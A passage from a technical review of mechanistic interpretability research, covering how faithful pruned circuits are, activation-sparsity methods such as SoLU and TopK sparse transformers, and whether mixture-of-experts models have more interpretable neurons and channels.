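Gao and colleagues also checked that ablating only the circuit badly damages performance. This check would expose the nonsense circuit, because the intact model already can't do the nonsense task, so ablation can't damage its performance. It probably wouldn't expose the missing attention pattern, because the intact model also relies on the value nodes in that circuit. Removing them should damage performance even though the circuit leaves out the queries and keys.

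Removing a circuit can also have little effect because the model has other ways to do the task. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted circuits of 20 neurons for 16 short-story prompts. On average, the circuits gave the correct word almost exactly the same probability as the full model. But for five prompts, more than a fifth of that probability remained after the circuit was removed, and for some of them much of it remained. The circuits were enough to produce the prediction, but other parts of the model also supported it.

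Both kinds of test compare outputs, so a circuit can pass and still reach the answer in a different way from the full model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, calls a circuit faithful if it gives nearly the same result as the full model when everything outside the circuit is mean-ablated.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and co-authors proposed in 2022, is stricter. It has two conditions:

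1. If an explanation treats two values of a node as having the same meaning, swapping them must not affect performance.
2. If an explanation treats a node as irrelevant, replacing its value with one from any other text in the training data must not affect performance.

In the string-closing circuit, channel 460 is positive for a double quote. Under the first condition, the model should close a double-quoted string just as well if this channel's value is replaced with its value from another double-quoted string. Under the second condition, the circuit should still work when every node outside it takes its value from unrelated code. This condition is much harder to meet than one based on mean ablation, because the circuit has to work despite the variation in all the other nodes.

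Gao and colleagues say that their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". Circuits for some tasks come close to meeting the first condition, since they still work when each node can take only two values, but circuits for other tasks do not. In early experiments, they found the second condition much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, even on its own. They say in the abstract that they validate the circuits "with considerable rigor", which is fair compared with earlier work on such fine-grained circuits, but in the appendix they describe the circuits as by no means maximally faithful.

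They defend mean ablation by arguing that pushing a model into unusual states should hurt performance much more often than it helps. This is reasonable for a randomly chosen set of nodes, but pruning searches for the rare sets where ablation helps, and the nonsense task shows that such sets exist.

Gao and colleagues also argue, more convincingly, that mean ablation makes the circuit include parts that activation patching lets it leave out. Activation patching, a common alternative, replaces a node's value with its value on a paired prompt that has the opposite answer. In their task about variable types, both prompts use the same variable name, so the swap leaves the name in place. The circuit can then leave out the part that copies the name, even though the task depends on it. Mean ablation removes the name, so the circuit has to include that part. Gao and colleagues found that patching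 gave better scores but less satisfying circuits. Causal scrubbing avoids the problem with paired prompts because it draws replacement values from all the training text.

### Leaving some of the other nodes on

The commenter who described the cancellation problem also suggests a fix. The search still chooses which nodes to keep, but it ablates only a subset of the others. Either the search picks this subset at random, or a second optimiser, called the adversary, picks the subset that maximises the task loss. In the example above, the adversary would leave node B on, and the circuit would fail. According to the commenter, this also removes the need to freeze the normalisation, presumably because the adversary can leave enough nodes on to keep the residual stream at its normal size.

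The commenter's group makes the adversary choose one subset for a whole batch of prompts. If it could choose a different subset for every prompt, it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in the other nodes.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use adversarial ablation to split the weights of a dense 67-million-parameter language model into simple components. They require the important components to reproduce the model's output no matter which of the others are fully or partly on. They show that the approach is practical on a small language model, but they don't apply it to circuits in weight-sparse models.

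Avoiding a direct search for low task loss might also reduce the problem. Drori expects attribution graphs, which trace how learned features affect one another, to be more faithful because they are not found through such a search. But these graphs can mislead in other ways. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model whose true circuits are known to show that cross-layer transcoders, which are often used to build such graphs, can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations that gives the same output.

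### What remains of the sparse–dense comparison

Drori says the results show a flaw in the pruning algorithm but give little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. Drori proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. No such follow-up appears to have been published.

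Gao and colleagues pruned the sparse and dense models in the same way, so unfaithful pruning doesn't necessarily explain the 16-fold difference. If the method makes both kinds of circuit too small by the same factor, the ratio between them is correct. But the factor could be larger for dense models, which have more connections and so perhaps more cancelling effects for pruning to exploit. A better method would then increase the sparse models' advantage. The factor could also be larger for sparse models, and only rerunning the comparison with a better method would settle the question.

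The best evidence that doesn't depend on pruning comes from Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, who tested a pair of short-story models from Drori's work. They removed one weight at a time from the intact model, so no search could combine ablations to create a new effect. The sparse model still did much better than the dense one, most clearly for weights with large effects. About a quarter of these weights passed the strictest test in the sparse models, while the dense models had hardly any weights with effects that large. The test doesn't measure how many connections a task needs.

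How a model becomes sparse also seems to affect the size of its circuits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed weights from already-trained image models, and their circuits became larger. In one model, removing the smallest 70% of the weights increased circuit size, measured as a share of all nodes, by 3.75 percentage points. The smaller circuits in Gao and colleagues' models may therefore depend on training under the sparsity limit, and not just on having many zero weights.

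It is also unclear how much a sparse model's circuits reveal about a dense model. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and weight-sparse models to choose the next step in short logic proofs. They grouped each circuit's connections by properties such as layer and type, then compared the ten most important groups in a dense model with those in a model that had 75% of its weights set to zero. The overlap was 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.155 for a random baseline. Many attention heads had tied scores, so their overlap depended on how the ties were broken. It was 0.666 when Sheng and Fu broke ties by the heads' order in the model, and 0.028 when they broke them at random.

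At other levels of sparsity, the groups of connections overlapped more than the random baseline, so the circuits may have something in common. The sparse model in the main comparison also keeps a quarter of its weights, which makes it far less sparse than the models of Gao and colleagues. Still, two models can do the same task well without sharing a recognisable circuit, so using a sparse model to explain a dense one requires testing directly whether their circuits match.

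## Limiting how many neurons are active

Activation sparsity limits how many neurons can be active on any one input, without restricting the network's connections. Spreading one feature over many neurons uses up this limit, so training should favour giving each feature its own neuron. Researchers tried versions of this idea years before the weight-sparse language models, with mixed results.

### Softmax linear units

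Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function in a transformer's MLP blocks. The paper came out before their toy-model study of superposition, which the first section described. Their new function uses softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives much larger shares to larger numbers. A softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each neuron's value by its share:

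SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x lists the values of all the neurons in the layer, so a neuron's output depends on the other neurons as well as on its own value. In a layer of four neurons, if one neuron carries a feature alone, x might be (4, 0, 0, 0), and the output is about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If all four share the feature equally, x might be (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same length. Each value is then multiplied by one quarter, so the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the length falls from 4 to 1. SoLU therefore mostly preserves a feature on a single neuron and shrinks one that several neurons share.

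On its own, SoLU made neurons look much easier to interpret, but it hurt the model's predictions about as much as making the model 30–50% smaller, as we would expect if superposition were useful to the model. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after the SoLU, which let models of up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters perform as well as ordinary ones.

The LayerNorm also undoes some of what SoLU does. It rescales its input to a standard size, so it gives the same output for (0.2, 0.1, 0, 0) as for (2, 1, 0, 0). This can restore the strength of a feature that SoLU has shrunk. Elhage and colleagues point out that the LayerNorm completely cancels the division inside the softmax. The model behaves as if each neuron multiplied its value by its own exponential, x · exp(x), without competition between neurons. The competition appears only in the activations that the researchers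 inspected, which come before the LayerNorm. The exponential still favours large values, so it may still push some features onto single neurons, while others survive in small activations spread across many neurons.

To measure the effect, the researchers inspected 60 random neurons from each of ten models, five with SoLU and five without, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron reading text that strongly activated it. They marked a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable without SoLU and about 60% with it. At 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the standard 16-layer model and the SoLU one, so SoLU may not account for the whole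 gain.

Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about this measure. Strong activations show what a neuron responds to most, but SoLU might hide other features in the small activations. For example, one of their neurons responds to base64 text, which looks like random letters and digits. A neuron like this would still pass the test if it also responded weakly to ten unrelated things. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made this seem less likely, especially when researchers optimise for clean strong activations.

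Some other activation functions also shrink values without setting them to zero. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, suggest that gated linear units reduce entanglement because they multiply each value by a learned gate between 0 and 1. But the gate is never exactly 0, so weak features can still get through.

### Toy models with a threshold

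A negative bias in a ReLU neuron sets a threshold that can silence weak activations completely. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, studied such thresholds in networks where they had chosen the features and could check which ones each neuron responded to.

They used a fixed random matrix to compress 512 features into 64 dimensions, with about eight features active at a time. A network then had to recover the features from the 64 numbers, using a hidden layer with an adjustable number of neurons. To score a neuron, they switched on one feature at a time and divided the neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses. A neuron that responds to one feature at 0.9 and to two others at 0.05 each scores 0.9. They generally called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

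Networks with 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features, reached the same loss at different learning rates but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. The loss therefore did not favor solutions with more monosemantic neurons, even though the network had plenty of neurons.

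The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, while the most polysemantic ones had positive biases. As in the toy model in the first section, a negative bias removes interference. Suppose a neuron receives 0.8 when its own feature is present and 0.2 from interference when the feature is absent. With a bias of −0.3, the neuron outputs 0.5 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and the next layer can scale the 0.5 back up.

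Jermyn and colleagues then started training with biases near −1, low enough to keep every neuron inactive. An inactive ReLU has zero gradient, so they made the biases decay slowly towards zero until neurons began to respond. They switched this decay off for the second half of training. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, with slightly lower loss than before. Penalising activity directly gave comparable results.

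Adding neurons also made networks more monosemantic. A network with modestly more neurons than features could have at least one monosemantic neuron for every feature, but it needed more computation. A simple attempt to reduce that computation through sparsity raised the loss substantially. Even the most monosemantic networks had a band of about 64 highly polysemantic neurons, roughly one for each input dimension. These neurons mainly adjust the confidence of the network's output.

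The method has limits even in toy models. Once more than about 64 features are active at a time, they outnumber the input dimensions and the neurons become more polysemantic. The method was also less reliable when the network had to compute something new, the absolute value of each feature. A negative starting bias was not enough for this task without a higher learning rate or less weight decay. The more monosemantic networks did have lower loss on it.

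### Polysemantic neurons by accident

Encouraging sparse activity can also mix features. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2024) shows that a penalty on activations, or noise in the neurons, can produce polysemantic neurons even when there are enough neurons for every feature. The paper calls this incidental polysemanticity.

A neuron can end up responding to two unrelated things because of the random initial weights. By chance, one neuron correlates slightly better with a feature than the others do, and training strengthens that correlation. In an example from Lecomte and colleagues, the same neuron happens to be the best match for both dogs and airplanes, so training may strengthen both correlations.

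A simplified calculation shows how a penalty can make such an overlap permanent. Suppose the penalty is the sum of the absolute activations, and the code for each feature must have length 1. If two neurons share a feature equally, each has an activation of about 0.71, so the penalty is about 1.41. If one neuron carries the feature alone, the penalty is 1. The penalty therefore concentrates each feature on a single neuron, usually the one that matched it best at the start.

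If one neuron represents both dogs and airplanes, moving airplanes to an unused neuron would reduce the error on inputs that contain both. During the move, however, the two neurons would share the airplane feature, and its penalty would rise from 1 to as much as 1.41 before falling back to 1. When dogs and airplanes rarely occur together, the reduction in error may be too small to outweigh this rise, and training then leaves both features on the same neuron.

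Such overlaps would be common even with many spare neurons. If 512 features were each assigned to one of 1,024 neurons at random, about 128 pairs would share a neuron. With ten times as many neurons, about 13 pairs still would. Training would separate some of them, since the error is large if the network can't represent the two features distinctly. But two features with opposite signs can share a neuron with little error, as in the two-feature example in the first section.

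Shi and colleagues note that the results establish this mechanism in stylised settings, although Lecomte and colleagues also observed it in trained models. It is unclear how often the mechanism occurs in language models.

### A language model with eight active neurons per layer

SoLU leaves small activations in place, whereas a hard limit sets most of them to exactly zero. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina apply such a limit to the MLP blocks of small language models. Each block computes:

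MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

Here x is the vector that the block reads from the residual stream, and V_in turns it into one number per neuron. After the ReLU, TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. V_out then adds up the output vectors of the remaining active neurons, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. If six neurons have the values (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0.1, 0.7, 0) and K is 2, TopK returns (0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0.7, 0). The model selects neurons separately for each token.

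The researchers trained 35 models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each model has five layers and 256 residual channels. The models cover every combination of seven widths, from 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer (1 to 64 times the number of residual channels), and five activation limits (K = 8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit). Every 1,000 steps, the researchers gave new random weights to neurons that were almost never active.

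Most of the analysis used a model with 8,192 neurons per layer and K = 8, so about one neuron in a thousand was active on any token. About 3.5% of its neurons were dead. Doubling the width at the same K raised this to 22.9%, so much of the extra width would have gone unused.

### The cost in width

Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the validation losses of the 35 models. With M as the width multiplier (the number of neurons divided by the number of residual channels), the loss is approximately:

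L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Reducing the limit K eightfold, from 64 to 8, multiplies the predicted loss by 8^0.015, or about 1.03. To cancel this 3% increase, the model's width must grow by a factor of 8^(0.015/0.038), or about 2.3, which is much less than eight.

This estimate is fairly uncertain. Using the ends of the confidence intervals for the two exponents gives factors from about 1.9 to 3.0. The formula also predicts a loss of about 1.44 for the main model, but the measured loss was 1.466, an error more than half as large as the 3% effect of changing K.

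The factor of 2.3 also comes from comparing two models that both have sparse activations. An ordinary dense model reaches the same loss as the main model with only 1,024 neurons per layer, so models with sparse activations need about eight times the width to match it. The sparse model also has to compute all 8,192 values before it can find the largest eight, so having few active neurons saves computation only in the second half of the block.

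### Scoring neurons with AutoInterp

The researchers measured interpretability with AutoInterp, which tests whether a written description of a neuron predicts when it is active. GPT-4o-mini first reads the passages that activate the neuron most strongly and writes a description. Using only that description, it then predicts which of 20 new examples activate the neuron. Half of them do, so guessing gives a score of 0.5 on average. A model's score is the average accuracy over 100 of its neurons, chosen at random.

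| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, K = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

A score of 0.866 means about 17 correct answers out of 20, compared with about 12 for the dense model with the same loss. Width alone seems to help a little, but the equally wide dense model still scores far below the sparse one. This is good evidence that limiting activity makes neurons easier to describe. The difference is much too large to come from the choice of 100 neurons.

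The comparison covers only one training run of each model, because all 35 models used the same random seed and data order. If incidental polysemanticity depends on the initial weights, other seeds could give somewhat different scores. Besides the dense models, the researchers report scores for only one value of K, so it isn't clear whether eight active neurons are necessary or 64 would do almost as well.

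AutoInterp improves on the SoLU test because it checks descriptions against new text, including text that doesn't activate the neuron. But it chooses the active examples in proportion to how strongly they activate the neuron, so weak activations still count for less. The researchers also inspected 20 neurons by hand, at both weak and strong activations, and found a specific concept for each neuron. One responds to loud noises, and another responds when a character learns a lesson at the end of a story.

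Some weak activations don't fit these labels. A neuron in the fourth layer responds most strongly to a colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising. It also activates, at about a tenth of its peak, on the first word of "It was foolish to throw the telephone away". TopK selects activations by rank, so a weak one survives if few other neurons are stronger. The limit leaves less room for weak activations to carry a second meaning, but they still can.

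Limiting MLP activity separates features only at the neurons and doesn't remove superposition from the rest of the model. Even if each of the 8,192 neurons has one meaning, their output vectors overlap in only 256 residual channels, and later layers have to separate them again. The limit also doesn't apply to attention. The weight-sparse models, in contrast, also restrict how features use the residual channels.

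### Circuits of a dozen neurons

Korznikov and colleagues also looked for small circuits that predict the next word. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. They ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and searched for a small set that could reproduce it with all other neurons set to zero. Eleven neurons were enough to keep 95% of the original probability.

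In the first layer, some of these neurons respond to the words "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers represent hunger and a named character, and neurons in later layers make "eat" more likely. To test the hunger neuron, the researchers multiplied its activation by −5. The probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" dropped sharply, while those of unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" rose.

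They repeated the search on 15 more prompts, and 15 of the 16 circuits reached 95% of the original probability within 50 neurons. The median size was 12 neurons, with a range of 3 to 49. These sizes count only MLP neurons, and all of attention stays switched on, so they aren't comparable with the circuit sizes of Gao and colleagues, who also prune attention. Each circuit also explains only one prompt, and the researchers did not extract circuits from a dense model for comparison.

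Other parts of the model can support the same prediction as the circuit. In the clearest case, three neurons were enough for the model to predict "mirror" after a sentence about a girl brushing her hair. But when the researchers removed only those three neurons, "mirror" kept about 90% of its original probability.

### Compressing sparse neurons into dense ones

The sparse model can also be used to test the hypothesis from the first section, that a dense network is a compressed copy of a wider and sparser one. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of the sparse model's middle layer, which has 8,192. Its squared error was 7.8% of the normalised total, so it was a close but imperfect copy.

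To see how the sparse neurons were distributed across the dense ones, they averaged the activity of every dense neuron over the inputs on which a given sparse neuron was active. On average, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of this activity, and each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. These numbers are consistent, because if 8,192 sparse neurons each use 20 of the 1,024 dense ones, each dense neuron is used by 160 sparse neurons on average.

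One dense neuron, for example, combined four sparse neurons that help predict body parts after "own", verbs after "they", words such as "again" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". Someone who saw only the dense layer would find a neuron with several unrelated meanings, but the researchers could trace each meaning back to a separate sparse neuron.

The exact counts depend on how the researchers matched sparse neurons to dense ones. They averaged the dense activity over the inputs that activate a given sparse neuron, but up to seven other sparse neurons can be active on each input, so the average also includes responses to those. This could make a feature look more spread out than it is. It could also partly explain the finding that sparse neurons that are often active together use similar sets of dense neurons, because their averages share many inputs.

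As a separate check on the weights, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the weight vectors of the sparse neurons that each dense neuron draws on, in proportion to how much it draws on each. The cosine similarity between this average and the dense neuron's actual weights was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the matches. The relationship is real, but the average accounts for only about 36% of the squared length of the dense weights, so they overstate the result when they describe the dense weights as a linear combination of the sparse features.

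The experiment shows that compressing a sparse layer produces polysemantic neurons, as the hypothesis predicts. It doesn't show that ordinary dense models become polysemantic in the same way, because they learn from text rather than by copying a sparse layer. It also covers only one layer of a model that can write only simple stories. Korznikov and colleagues note that a model of this size can't represent abstract reasoning, world knowledge or long-range dependencies. They propose using the model mainly to test other methods, such as SAEs and transcoders, against neurons that are already known.

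### Combining sparse activations with sparse weights

The weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues also limit activations, but much less strictly. They keep the one in four activations with the largest magnitudes, whether positive or negative. The limit applies to neurons, attention queries, keys and values, and what each block reads from and writes to the residual stream, but not to the residual stream itself.

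Selecting these values takes significant time. Gao and colleagues found that searching for a cutoff value was much faster than the standard method of sorting them. They also report that approximate selection seems to be good enough during training, as long as the last few steps use exact selection.

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of the activation limit by varying it while keeping the total number of weights and the number of nonzero weights fixed. They compared the models on pretraining loss and circuit size. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between the two, so weight sparsity alone doesn't explain their small circuits. But a limit that was too strict gave a worse trade-off than a looser one.

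One possible reason is that the limit is the same for every token. Suppose a token calls for twelve features but only eight neurons may be active. The model must either drop four features or combine some features on the same neurons, which is the mixing that the limit is supposed to prevent. A strict limit could therefore make the model less capable and its neurons more polysemantic. Extra width would help only if the model could give common combinations of features their own neurons, and those neurons would not stand for single features.

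Gao and colleagues also say that weight sparsity allows more neurons to be active before features become polysemantic. They don't explain the mechanism in detail, but one possible reason is that a neuron with sparse weights receives fewer nonzero inputs that could carry interference. If a block reads 2,048 residual channels and a quarter are nonzero, a neuron with dense weights receives 512 nonzero inputs, while a neuron that reads only 20 channels receives five on average. Most of the other active features can't affect the sparse neuron because it isn't connected to the channels that carry them.

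This would explain why the two studies use such different limits. In the models of Korznikov and colleagues, every neuron takes input from all the residual channels, so keeping most neurons inactive is the main protection against interference. Sparse weights provide some of that protection, so more neurons can be active. The evidence for this claim is indirect because the experiment measured circuit size and loss, not how many meanings each neuron had. A more direct test would vary both limits in otherwise identical models and score the neurons with AutoInterp or a similar method, especially at weak activations.

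## Routing inputs to separate experts

A mixture-of-experts layer computes only the neurons in the few experts that its router picks for each token. The TopK limit in the previous section instead selects neurons after the layer has computed all of them. Developers of large language models adopted the mixture-of-experts design mainly to save computation, but it might also keep unrelated features apart, since tokens that go to different experts don't share neurons.

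### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

The experts usually replace a transformer's MLP block, and each is a small MLP with its own weights. A router multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix with one row per expert, which gives every expert a score. The layer then runs the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the k selected experts

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is its share, which a softmax computes from the scores. Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. A softmax over the two highest scores gives shares of 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 0.73E₁(x) + 0.27E₂(x). The layer does not run experts 3 and 4 for this input. Some models apply the softmax to all the scores before selecting experts, so the selected shares add up to less than 1.

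Training usually includes a load-balancing penalty, which encourages the router to use all experts about equally. Without it, the router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others barely learn.

The open language model OLMoE-1B-7B has 64 experts in each layer and uses eight per token, so only an eighth of the expert weights act on any one token. The model is still weight-dense because other tokens can use the remaining weights. Within a selected expert, each of the 1,024 neurons takes input from every residual channel, as in an ordinary MLP.

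### The proposal to combine routing with sparse weights

Gao and colleagues found that sparse weights allow more neurons to be active before features become polysemantic. They suggest that expert sparsity could similarly allow more nonzero weights before the model starts computing in superposition, because the model wouldn't use every parameter on every pass.

Suppose a layer has 64 experts with 10,000 nonzero weights each, and uses eight experts per token. It holds 640,000 nonzero weights, but only 80,000 of them act on a given token, and the rest can't cause interference on that token. Without routing, a layer would apply all 640,000 to every token. A layer with only 80,000 would have less room for separate computations, so it might have to use the same weights for several.

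Gao and colleagues propose weight-sparse mixture-of-experts models but did not train one. They say they are excited about the idea for both interpretability and efficiency. The efficiency argument is fairly clear, since an expert is a compact block of weights, which a GPU can skip more easily than scattered zeros. For interpretability, they cite the toy study *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*.

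### A toy model with several experts

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* adds routing to the toy model from the first section, which compresses n features into m dimensions and reconstructs them with a ReLU. Each expert has its own weight matrix W and bias, and produces its own reconstruction. The router chooses experts based on the original, uncompressed features. This makes routing easier than in a language model, where the router receives only the residual stream, in which features may already overlap.

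The study measures superposition separately in each expert. The length of the column Wᵢ shows how strongly the expert represents feature i, from about 0 if it ignores the feature to about 1 if it stores it fully. The feature's dimensionality is the share of a dimension that it has to itself:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all the features in the expert, including i. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. Two features of equal length that point in opposite directions each have a dimensionality of 1/2.

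The main comparison uses 100 features. A dense model has 20 dimensions, and three routed models divide the same total among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense model stored more features per dimension than the routed models, which stored close to one. It also had a lower loss at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The routed models therefore had less superposition partly because they represented fewer features. This result does not fully support the abstract's suggestion that routing might improve interpretability "without sacrificing performance".

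The effect of adding more experts is also uncertain because the paper defines part of its formula for features per dimension in two ways. The formula weights each expert by its use and then divides by k, the number of experts the model uses at a time. The paper describes this weight both as the probability that the model uses the expert, which adds up to k across all experts, and as the expert's average share, which adds up to 1. If the calculation used shares, dividing by k would halve the result for the model with ten experts, where k is 2, and cut it to a fifth for the model with 20, where k is 5. The comparison between the four-expert model and the dense model isn't affected, because k is 1 for the four-expert model.

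Routing also changed how features entered superposition. In a dense toy model, a small change in a feature's rarity or importance can abruptly switch it from being ignored to having its own dimension, or from having its own dimension to sharing one. Elhage and colleagues called this a phase change. In models with two or three experts, the transitions were mostly gradual. But each expert had as many dimensions as the whole dense model, so a model with two experts had twice as many in total, which could explain some of the difference. The models also had only two or three features.

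Which features an expert separated depended heavily on the router's initial weights. In a model with 20 features and four experts, the researchers chose these weights by hand:

| Features assigned to each expert at the start | Features it separated after training |
|---|---|
| One feature | Only that feature |
| Five random features | Only the most important one or few |
| Five features in order of importance | The first expert separated four of its five; the others separated none of theirs |

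In a larger experiment with ordinary random initial weights, 461 of 1,000 experts separated no features. Assigning features to experts at the start reduced the number to 335. Routing therefore doesn't remove the dependence on chance that Lecomte and colleagues found in dense networks. When all features were equally important, the experts represented all of them in superposition.

In principle, enough experts could remove superposition from this toy model. If at most three of 100 features are active at once, each possible set of three could have its own expert with three dimensions. No features would have to share a dimension, but the model would need 161,700 experts.

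### Testing single neurons in language models

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested whether neurons in full-sized mixture-of-experts models are less polysemantic than those in dense models. It compared OLMoE-1B-7B, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b, GLM-4.7-Flash and Mixtral-8x7B with six dense models with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

Their method, k-sparse probing, measures how many neurons a simple classifier needs to detect a concept. They used 58 concepts, such as whether a word is a verb or whether a token is in the denominator of a LaTeX fraction. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of it. They found the k neurons whose average activations differed most between examples and non-examples, then trained a classifier on those neurons alone. They scored it on new tokens by F1, which combines precision (the share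 of its positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of examples it finds). If the classifier does well with k = 1, a single neuron is enough to detect the concept, whereas a concept that needs 64 neurons is more spread out.

Herbst and colleagues repeated this for every layer and expert, and kept the best result for each concept. They plot the scores for k from 1 to 64. At k = 1, they describe the experts' scores as often near-perfect, while the dense models scored poorly. The gap was largest there, and it appeared in all four categories of concepts: parts of speech, LaTeX, code and general text.

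Herbst and colleagues matched mixture-of-experts models with dense models by active parameters, the number used on each token, which makes the computation per token roughly similar. The mixture-of-experts models therefore had more parameters in total. To check whether this explained their advantage, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-7B, a dense model of about the same total size. OLMoE still did better, even though OLMo-7B uses about seven times as many parameters per token. In some of the other pairs, the two models come from different families, so their training data and compute probably differ too.

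But taking the best result favors the experts. OLMoE has 16 layers with 64 experts each, so every concept has 1,024 chances of a good score, compared with 32 in OLMo-7B, one for each layer. This also complicates the finding that neurons become less polysemantic as routing becomes sparser. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts on each token, scored better than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25%, but it also has 6,144 experts across all its layers, compared with Mixtral's 256.

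The probes for an expert also use only the tokens that the router sends to it. This is reasonable for studying what the expert's neurons do in practice. If a neuron would respond to both denominators and dates, but the router sends all the dates elsewhere, the neuron responds only to denominators in the running model. The score then reflects the combined effect of the router and the neuron.

Filtering the tokens can also inflate F1, because Herbst and colleagues balance the examples before filtering. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are examples of the concept, a classifier that labels every token positive has an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on the balanced data for a dense model. Unless they balanced the data again after filtering, some experts could score well without having a useful neuron.

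Even a fair score of nearly 1 wouldn't prove that a neuron is monosemantic, because the neuron might also respond to a second feature that appears in few of the test tokens. The study gives reasonable evidence that many concepts are easier to read from single neurons in mixture-of-experts models, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

### Designing experts to be easier to interpret

The survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues describes two architectures, MoE-X and Monet, designed to make experts more interpretable than standard ones. MoE-X combines expert sparsity with activation sparsity. Its experts are wide and use ReLUs instead of smooth activation functions, so many neurons are exactly zero, and its router takes sparsity into account.

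Monet is instead designed to have so many experts that each can specialise in something very narrow. Storing hundreds of thousands of separate experts would take too much memory, so Monet builds them by combining shared parts. Two lists of 500 parts, for example, give 250,000 possible pairs. According to the survey, having so many experts makes routing harder to train and leaves some experts underused. The survey does not report interpretability scores or losses for either design, so it can't show how much either one improves interpretability or worsens the loss.

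*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) cites Monet as evidence that routing becomes easier to interpret with many more experts. It also cautions that some designs need more experts than is compute-optimal.

*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) limits each expert to writing to a single residual channel. In a standard layer, every expert can write to every channel, so two experts with separate neurons can still mix their outputs. In the new design, each layer has 768 experts and 768 channels. Each expert reads all the channels but writes to one that no other expert in the layer can write to. The router selects 38 experts per token.

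This seems to be the closest published model to the combination that Gao and colleagues proposed. Each neuron has 767 of its 768 output weights fixed at zero, unlike in a standard expert. Its input weights are still dense, so it has far more than a few dozen connections.

Mankash and colleagues trained 19-layer models on 10 billion tokens of scientific text and code. To see how readable a channel was, they gave a language model 20 passages in which the layer wrote strongly to that channel. The language model described what the passages had in common, and then scored how well the description fitted 20 other passages for the same channel. Because a vague description can fit almost anything, the researchers also tested a description borrowed from another channel. If the correct description scores r and the borrowed one scores q, the channel's specificity is:

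specificity = (r − q)/(1 − q)

They repeated the test after randomly rotating the channels, to check whether the channels were more readable than arbitrary directions.

| Model | Prediction loss | Specificity | Specificity after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Standard mixture-of-experts | 2.220 | 0.268 | 0.289 |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.384 |

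The standard mixture-of-experts model predicted text best, but its channels were no easier to describe than random directions. Routing alone therefore didn't line up features with residual channels. Giving each expert its own channel made the channels more readable, but the loss was about 0.2 nats higher than the standard model's. Part of this difference may come from size, since the standard model has a third more parameters and uses about 3% more computation per token.

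The gain in readability may also come from sparse activity. In the new design, a layer writes to any given channel on only about 5% of tokens, while in the other two models it writes to every channel on every token. Testing a dense model with a TopK limit on its output channels would have helped separate the two explanations. The study also measured readability in only one trained model of each kind. It used passages with strong activations, so it could have missed other meanings that appear at weaker ones.

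### Whether ordinary experts have one meaning

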